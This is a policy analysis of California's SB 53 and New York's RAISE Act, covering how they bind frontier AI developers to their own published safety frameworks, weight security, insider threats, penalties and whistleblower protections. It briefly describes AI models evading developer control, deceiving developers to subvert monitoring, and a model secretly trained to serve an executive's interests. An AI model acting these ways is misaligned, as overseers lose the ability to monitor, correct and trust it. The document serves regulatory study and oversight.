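# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: how state law holds AI developers to their published security rules

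## Model weights, safety frameworks and why laws came to require them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, govern how the largest AI developers handle catastrophic risk. Both laws put their heaviest duties on the "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train) and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and make no false statement about following it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk and how it protects the weights of unreleased models, including from its own people. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in one of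 three listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

The companies write these documents themselves, and they can rewrite them.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Large language models have billions of them, which are stored in files once training ends. Anyone with a copy of the files can run or alter the model.

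Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which RAND's researchers thought an attacker might infer from the weights.

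A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this when someone else runs a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models carefully.

RAND identified two leaks of models that were near the frontier at the time, a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but considered only one of them indisputable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak doesn't count as a theft. With so few documented incidents, the argument for guarding weights rests mostly on what someone could do with a copy.

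Weights are easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets because a company can keep them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff and executives. Most people who work with a model never need to read the full files, and RAND recommended giving them interfaces that return the model's output and make the weights hard to copy. Much of weight security therefore depends on rules about who has access, who approves exceptions and who checks the logs. A company can publish such rules, but someone with enough authority can relax them quickly.

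### Insiders, up to the top

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders start with valid credentials and knowledge of the systems, so they don't have to break in as an outside attacker would. The known cases involve things closely related to model weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including chip designs and training software, for the benefit of China. The TrojAI report also describes an allegation in the Chinese press that an intern sabotaged a company's model training by tampering with code. If true, this shows that an insider can damage a model without stealing anything.

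*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) raises the possibility that people inside a company could use a powerful unreleased model for a large cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon without taking a copy of it.

The usual remedies are to give fewer people access and to watch those who have it. Both assume that someone more senior is watching. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why this assumption fails for executives, who often have "override authority on security controls", can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. Their main concern is the extreme case in which a chief executive has a model trained to secretly serve the executive's own interests. They think current models are not capable enough for the full version of this, but may become so in the near future.

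Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders of all kinds as moderately likely. They also warn about junior engineers, who have hands-on access to training and attract less notice than executives. Their examples of misconduct by company leaders are Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, none of which is an AI developer, so the argument rests on how controls are structured. A control that one person can switch off does not restrain that person. The argument doesn't depend on bad intent, because strict security slows research and an executive racing competitors can loosen a rule for reasons that seem respectable inside the company.

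Existing criminal law may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested the main US computer-crime statute against employees who use their legitimate access to tamper with a model. The statute looks even harder to apply to an executive who can grant that access.

### Promises that their authors could rewrite

Before any statute addressed these risks, companies made promises about them. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more had joined by mid-2024. One commitment covered unreleased model weights and explicitly included insider threats.

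In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept these commitments. They split each commitment into yes-or-no items and gave a pass only where a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the item. The three items on weight security were cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The sixteen companies averaged 17% on these items, or about eight passes out of a possible 48. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

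That figure measures only how much an outsider could confirm, which on weights was very little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sixteen companies barely develop models, and that a company may guard its weights well while saying nothing about it, sometimes for good security reasons. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, and there was no penalty for ignoring them.

Safety frameworks were a more detailed kind of promise. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules in which the company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's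 thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic committed to protect its weights more tightly and place tighter limits on what users could get from it.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to adopt policies of this type. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By METR's December 2025 version, the number had risen to twelve. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six Seoul signatories with no published framework, including Mistral.

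All twelve policies also allow for their own revision. This is reasonable, because companies keep learning about the risks and about their tests, and a rule from 2023 may be pointless or even harmful two years later. But a company can also use an update clause to change a rule it merely finds inconvenient, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which reason prompted a change. Unlike a contract, a voluntary framework has no other party who must agree to new terms.

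A company's own executives also tend to judge whether it has met its rules. In the excerpts METR collected, Microsoft's policy leaves the final decision on deploying a model to executive officers or their delegates, and Amazon's has senior leadership approve the safeguards. Public rules are still useful because employees and journalists can hold a company to them, and breaking them openly is embarrassing, but before the laws that embarrassment was roughly the only enforcement.

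### From SB 1047 to the two acts

California's first attempt at a law, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, went well beyond disclosure. It covered models above the same 10^26 threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, describes SB 1047's provisions. Developers would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a working shutdown capability before they trained a model, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance. Penalties for a first offence that caused or threatened serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

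Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He also faulted the bill for ignoring where and how people use a system. But in the same message he called for safety protocols and for clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

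Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to convene a working group, which published its findings on 17 June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) adopted the principle of "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own technology and independent parties should be able to check their claims. The report did not endorse a particular bill. It called it a clear priority for companies to disclose how well they can stop both insiders and outsiders from taking the weights of unreleased models. It also listed insider-threat detection and access controls among the practices where nobody outside the leading developers could tell what those companies did.

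They also wrote that transparency is "often insufficient" by itself and needs other means of verification. They said only that it was too early to tell whether the frameworks companies had already published would lead to real accountability.

Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new duties as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. According to the committee, amendments made over the summer to meet opponents' concerns removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

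SB 53 kept the size threshold that Newsom had criticised and added a revenue test. SB 1047 would have required companies above the threshold to be safe enough to satisfy the state, whereas SB 53, in the committee's words, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. Without the audits, the law also lost much of the "verify" in "trust but verify". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act, by then close to the Californian model, that December.

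### Breaking, lying and changing

Suppose a company's framework requires two named security officers to approve any copying of an unreleased model's weights. The chief executive wants a copy but does not want to ask them.

The executive can order the copy, but doing so breaks the published rule. It also puts the company in breach of SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. If the company later tells the public that it followed its procedures, it is lying, and a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements applies.

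Alternatively, the executive can have the two-officer rule deleted before ordering the copy. Then nobody has broken the current framework or said anything untrue. SB 53 requires the company to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change like this. The committee's account of the bill mentions no official who must approve the change and no test that the justification must pass. Do the two laws prevent an executive from weakening the protection of model weights in this way, or do they only ensure that the public hears about it, perhaps a month later?

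## California's SB 53: the duties to publish, follow and report truthfully

SB 53's formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its rules for developers are in sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code, and its whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of both, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

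Much of the act depends on the definition of catastrophic risk in section 22757.11. The three ways in which a frontier model can bring about such harm are that it:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
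- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can arise from storing a model as well as from training, using or releasing it, so poorly secured model weights can fall within the definition. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in similar form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

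The condition about human oversight excludes a cyberattack of any size from the definition of "catastrophic risk" if a person directs the model to carry it out, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. An insider who steered a copied model through an attack might therefore create no "catastrophic risk" under the statute. A model's help with a biological weapon would count regardless of who requested it.

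### The framework and its ten subjects

Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a framework. The document must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting and testing for the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those tests;
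4. reviewing the tests and mitigations when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside assessors;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all this happens;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use.

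SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding by requiring the company to "comply with" it, but the company decides how much to promise. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A promise of "appropriate access controls" binds a company much less tightly than a promise of two-person approval for every copy of the weights, so a lawyer drafting a framework has an obvious reason to prefer the looser wording.

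Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, complained to Fortune (2026) about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company picks its own plan and may change it, and the law only stops the company from violating the plan or lying about it. That fairly summarizes the duty to comply, but it omits the ten subjects the plan must cover and the reports to the state. How detailed a framework must be is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the design choices facing California at the start of implementation.

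Item 7, the one that directly concerns weights, covers cybersecurity practices against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It makes no exception for officers or directors, so "internal parties" on its face includes the chief executive. The word "unauthorized" weakens the item, because the act lets the company decide who can authorise a transfer. If the framework lets the chief executive approve a copy alone, the copy needs no other authorisation.

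The act also doesn't settle what "unreleased model weights" means. The phrase could cover only the weights of models that the public cannot use yet, or it could also cover those of models that people use over the internet while the files stay on the company's servers. The broader reading would protect many more files. Item 7 also doesn't mention access. The committee's analysis paraphrased it as covering "unauthorized access or modification", but the enacted wording is "modification or transfer", so item 10, if any item does, would cover an employee who runs an unreleased model without copying or altering it.

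Item 10 covers internal use, and its only example is the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight of it. The item does not exclude people who circumvent oversight, but a company could write a respectable-looking section on internal use that deals only with model behavior. Item 4 adds that the framework must cover the review that precedes extensive internal use, but it does not define "extensively".

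Item 9 requires only that the framework describe governance practices "to ensure implementation of these processes", though it could have addressed controls that one person can switch off. The act doesn't require an independent security officer, a board committee or any separation between the people who want access and the people who grant it. A company may adopt such arrangements voluntarily, and if it writes them into the framework, it has to follow them for as long as they stay there.

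### Changing the framework

Under section 22757.12(b), a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The same subdivision requires the developer to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

The act does not define "material". The enacted text also requires no approval for a change and sets no standard for the justification, so a company could write that a rule was slowing research. The public has no right to advance notice of the change. AGORA's text also does not require the company to mark what has changed or keep the old version online, so an outsider who wants to compare the two versions may need to have saved a copy of the old one.

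The 30 days appear to run from the modification itself, so a company may be working under new rules while its website still shows the old ones. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. It is probably the new one, because the 30-day allowance would make little sense for a change that takes effect at once if the old version still applied, but a court could disagree.

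Item 6 may limit how freely a company can change its framework. Because the framework has to describe how the company updates it, a company could commit itself to a procedure, such as a board vote and two weeks' notice to staff, and an executive who skipped the procedure would breach the duty to comply. But the company chooses the procedure, and a framework that allows management to revise it at any time also describes how the company updates it.

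Anthropic argued in its letter supporting the bill, which the committee reproduced, that without such a law competition could push laboratories to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". SB 53 addresses the concern about disclosure by requiring companies to keep publishing a framework. To deter them from weakening their safety programs, it relies on embarrassment and on how rivals, customers, staff and legislators respond to a revised framework.

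### Public reports on released models, private ones on internal use

Section 22757.12(c) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer's report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to meet its framework's requirements.

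However, a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A model that stays inside the company never requires a transparency report. The company therefore does not have to publish any document specifically about its newest unreleased model, whose weights are the most sensitive.

Subdivision (d) partly fills that gap, though not publicly. It requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version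 of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, and the committee lists dropping that requirement among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents.

Business groups objected even to the confidential version. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. The security concern is reasonable, since a state office holding summaries from several laboratories makes an attractive target. But the companies write the summaries, which need not contain exploitable detail. The phrase "any assessment" may be a greater weakness, because a company that carried out few assessments would have little to send unless its framework committed it to more.

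### False statements and redactions

Section 22757.12(e) prohibits every frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own framework.

The clause is not limited by audience or format, so as written it covers a blog post, an interview or a letter to the state as well as the framework itself. It probably also covers the justification for a material modification, because a company that cited a security benefit it knew did not exist would be making a false statement about its management of catastrophic risk.

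The exception, another late amendment, covers only statements that were both "made in good faith" and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely announces that the company has followed its access rules, without asking anyone who would know, the statement may be in good faith but not reasonable.

Staying silent is safer for a large developer than making a false statement, but each transparency report it publishes must describe the steps it took under its framework. It does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally.

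Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Redaction is easiest to defend for the security of model weights, since a public list of who can open which server would help a thief. The public may therefore be able to see that a developer has rewritten its section on weights without learning what changed.

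SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such provision, so an investigator would have to use the office's general powers to obtain them.

### Critical safety incidents

The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
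- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deception case is the only one that does not require actual harm. If someone steals the complete weights of an unreleased model and nobody has yet died or been hurt as a result, the theft is not a critical safety incident under section 22757.11, and the company need not report it under this act. The committee records that late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

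A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, which largely addresses industry groups' objection that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days.

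Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

### Who pays, and how much

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act, but this section sets no penalty for them.

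The maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If an executive suspends an access rule for a month and staff make forty copies of the model weights, that could be one violation or forty.

The business groups thought the penalty was too harsh, describing it as a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error." They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing any penalty. The legislature did not add that grace period, but because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, a court could impose a smaller fine for a late form.

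The act places its duties on the developer and names no penalty for individual executives. If a chief executive orders a breach, the company pays the fine. Section 22757.15 also does not provide for a court order to stop a breach or restore a deleted safeguard, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek one. Section 5 of the act preserves remedies under other laws, so such an order might still be possible under one of them.

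### Whistleblowers

Because the state has no inspectors inside these companies, it is likely to learn of an undisclosed breach from an employee. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a policy or contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and must report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect employees who go public, even when danger is imminent.

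A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the phrase could cover a large share of a laboratory's staff or only part of its safety team, and expects that a court may have to decide. Information-security staff have a good argument for being covered, because the Labor Code's whistleblower provisions use their own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes unauthorised access to weights that causes loss of property, even if nobody is hurt, and the engineers who guard the weights are surely responsible for addressing that risk.

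Employees outside this group also have some protection. California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to the authorities, and a company now violates the law if it breaches its own framework. An ordinary engineer can therefore report that an executive bypassed a published access rule, or that the company never published its reasons for a material change. But if the company first changed the rule properly, there is no violation to report. In that case, the act protects only covered employees, and only if the danger meets the act's definition of catastrophic.

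Large frontier developers must also have a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. This exception is the only place where the act plainly provides for misconduct by a company's leaders. Read literally, however, it does not forbid a colleague from telling the accused about the report.

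LawAI found other weaknesses in the reporting channel. The act does not explain what makes the process reasonable, so the person running it could be an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also does not expressly bar a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report, which may be easy if few employees can use the channel. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation.

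An employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. The court can grant temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. A contributor to Tech Policy Press criticised the statute for omitting compensatory and punitive damages and predicted litigation over what relief is available. LawAI reads existing California law as providing damages, and the act's remedies add to those under other laws. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI does not expect to deter a company of this size.

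#### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of the bill extended these protections to any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, compared versions of the bill in December 2025 and found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes, had narrowed the protections. The governor's expert group had recommended covering contractors. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect both employees and contractors who report safety hazards.

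Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had backed an early draft, objected that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would reach the law's threshold.

Companies had pressed Wiener's office about trade secrets and bad publicity. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, defended the change, saying that if too many people had the protections, more people might use them unfairly. The sponsors wanted to balance protecting the public against the laboratories' concerns. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

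Gandhi's argument has some force for disclosures to the press, because they destroy a trade secret permanently. It is much weaker for confidential reports to the Attorney General, and section 1107.1 protects outside reports only if they go to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Excluding contractors is also hard to reconcile with the law's purpose, since LawAI notes that laboratories often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

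Under section 1107.1(a), a covered employee may report a violation of the act whether or not anyone has been hurt, and may also report a catastrophic danger that has not yet come about. The newspaper therefore went too far when it reported that, outside the catastrophic scenario, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. It apparently reached that conclusion because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or death, but that list determines who counts as a covered employee, not what the employee may report. When the newspaper asked Wiener whether the law protected warnings before harm, he correctly answered that he thought it would be "before or after". Rosenberg's point still holds, because SB 53 does not protect an employee who foresees a serious accident that falls below the threshold and involves no breach of law.

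### What California did in 2026

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and where large developers submit their summaries of risks from internal use. LawAI concluded that if a summary is worrying, Cal OES has no clear power to make the company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

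From 2027 the office must also produce an annual report on incidents, with the data anonymised and aggregated. The public will therefore not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on whistleblower complaints.

A third agency, the California Department of Technology, is reviewing who should be subject to the act. It took public comments until 1 June 2026 and must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets a definition, which has been difficult. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Yet Anthropic had described itself in its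 letter of support as a company the bill would govern.

The enacted text of SB 53 contains no power to inspect a laboratory or check a company's practice against its framework, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Californian approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. They do recognise that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and fuller information on serious incidents. People who know this law move between its makers, its administrators and the companies it covers. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, has joined Anthropic.

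Attorney General Rob Bonta is responsible for enforcing SB 53. In February 2026 he said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). That month the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

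Bonta's department opened a formal investigation in September, after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that involved OpenAI's models. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena sought more details about model security and risks. Around the same time, Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

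A subpoena demands evidence without accusing anyone of a violation. In the opening summary of *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice described an inquiry into incidents, alongside broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with "California laws", but did not name SB 53. Still, such a subpoena is probably the state's best way to get the unredacted text that the act requires companies to keep.

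## New York's RAISE Act: what was passed, what was enacted and who enforces it

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a minimum standard for a developer's security and let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature replace it. The replacement, bill S8828, which she signed on 27 March 2026, shares most of its provisions with SB 53, including the framework's ten subjects, the duty to comply and the 30 days for publishing a material modification. Unlike SB 53, it also creates a regulator with a general power to write rules. The regulator might, for example, require a company to tell the state before weakening a protection.

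### The bill of June 2025

State senator Andrew Gounardes announced on 12 June 2025 that the State Senate had passed the bill (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

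The bill required such a company to have a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. The company would have drafted the protocol itself, as it drafts its framework under SB 53, but the bill set a standard for the contents. The protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, including physical, technical and administrative defences against unauthorised access to the models or misuse of them, "including by sophisticated actors". A company with weak security could therefore have broken the law even if it followed its own protocol.

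The bill also barred a company from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it. A company that used an unreleased model in its ordinary business would therefore have had to meet the same test as one that sold access to the public.

The company would have had to keep a full copy of the protocol, with a dated record of every revision, and show the protocol to the Attorney General or the state's homeland security division on request. It could have withheld only what federal law required it to withhold. If an executive had deleted a rule requiring two officers to approve any copy of the weights, the Attorney General could have argued that the remaining protections were not reasonable and asked a judge to order a remedy.

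The state might have lost that case. Expert witnesses could have disagreed about what was "reasonable", and the company could have pointed to rivals with equally loose rules. A company also had to have a protocol only before deploying a model, so the weights of its first frontier model could have gone without one throughout training.

### What changed between signature and replacement

According to the law firm Davis Polk, Hochul approved the act on 19 December 2025 on condition of agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's. Judging by those terms, she objected mainly to New York having its own regime. In her signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she also promised a new office to receive companies' reports. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a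 step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

The day's other announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described a law that was already due to be replaced. In it, Gounardes's office said the act required "basic safety and security protocols". The New York State Senate (2026) printed the replacement on 8 January, and it repealed the protocol requirement and everything attached to it.

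| Matter | Bill passed in June 2025 | Text enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of models | "Reasonable" protections against unauthorised access or misuse | A detailed account of the company's own practices |
| Dangerous models | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
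| Unredacted document | Two state agencies can demand it | No stated right to demand it |
| Court orders | The Attorney General can seek them | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reasons for a material change | None required | Published within 30 days |

The narrower definition of an incident may weaken the protection of weights more than any other change except the loss of the "reasonable" standard. The June bill's list of incidents included unauthorised access to weights and the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. An executive's decision to switch off a control might not have counted as a "failure", but if an employee had then taken the weights, the company would have had to report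 it within 72 hours.

The enacted text is stronger than the June bill in some respects. The June bill required companies to "implement" a protocol, which left courts to decide whether they had to follow it every day. The enacted text adds the words "comply with". It also includes "internal" parties among those who might take unreleased weights. Its false-statement clause no longer requires that the statement was made knowingly, but it also no longer expressly mentions omissions. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 to more than 50.

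Whether a company carries the heaviest duties now depends on its revenue rather than its spending on computing. A laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and sold very little would have been a "large developer" under the June 2025 version, but it is not a "large frontier developer" now.

A practitioner quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* saw "a lot of similarities" between the protocol and the framework. Their contents are similar, but under the June bill it would have been enough for the Attorney General to show that a company's security was unreasonably weak. Now the Attorney General must show that the company broke its own rules, misdescribed them, or failed to publish or report something the act requires.

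### Where New York departs from California

The frameworks that the two states require cover the same ten subjects, but their wording is not the same, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them "identical". SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the subjects, while New York's section 1421 requires a document that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. "Handles" points to what the company actually does. "In detail" gives the Attorney General an argument that a promise of "appropriate access controls" is too vague, and section 1427 lets her seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document".

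This could make it harder for a company to weaken its framework by making it vaguer, but it doesn't stop the company from adopting a weaker rule and describing it precisely. For example, a rule that lets the chief executive alone approve any copying of the weights would comply if the framework described it in detail. The company may also redact details from the public version to protect cybersecurity. Still, a developer that publishes one framework for both states has to meet New York's standard, so Californians may also get a more specific document.

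Section 1425 limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. This limit matters most for unreleased weights. If a company trains a model in another state and nobody in New York works on it or uses it, the model appears to fall outside the act until release, when its weights are no longer "unreleased". A few engineers working on the model in a Manhattan office would probably be enough to bring it under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the law as applying to developers who make models available in New York, which is narrower than the wording.

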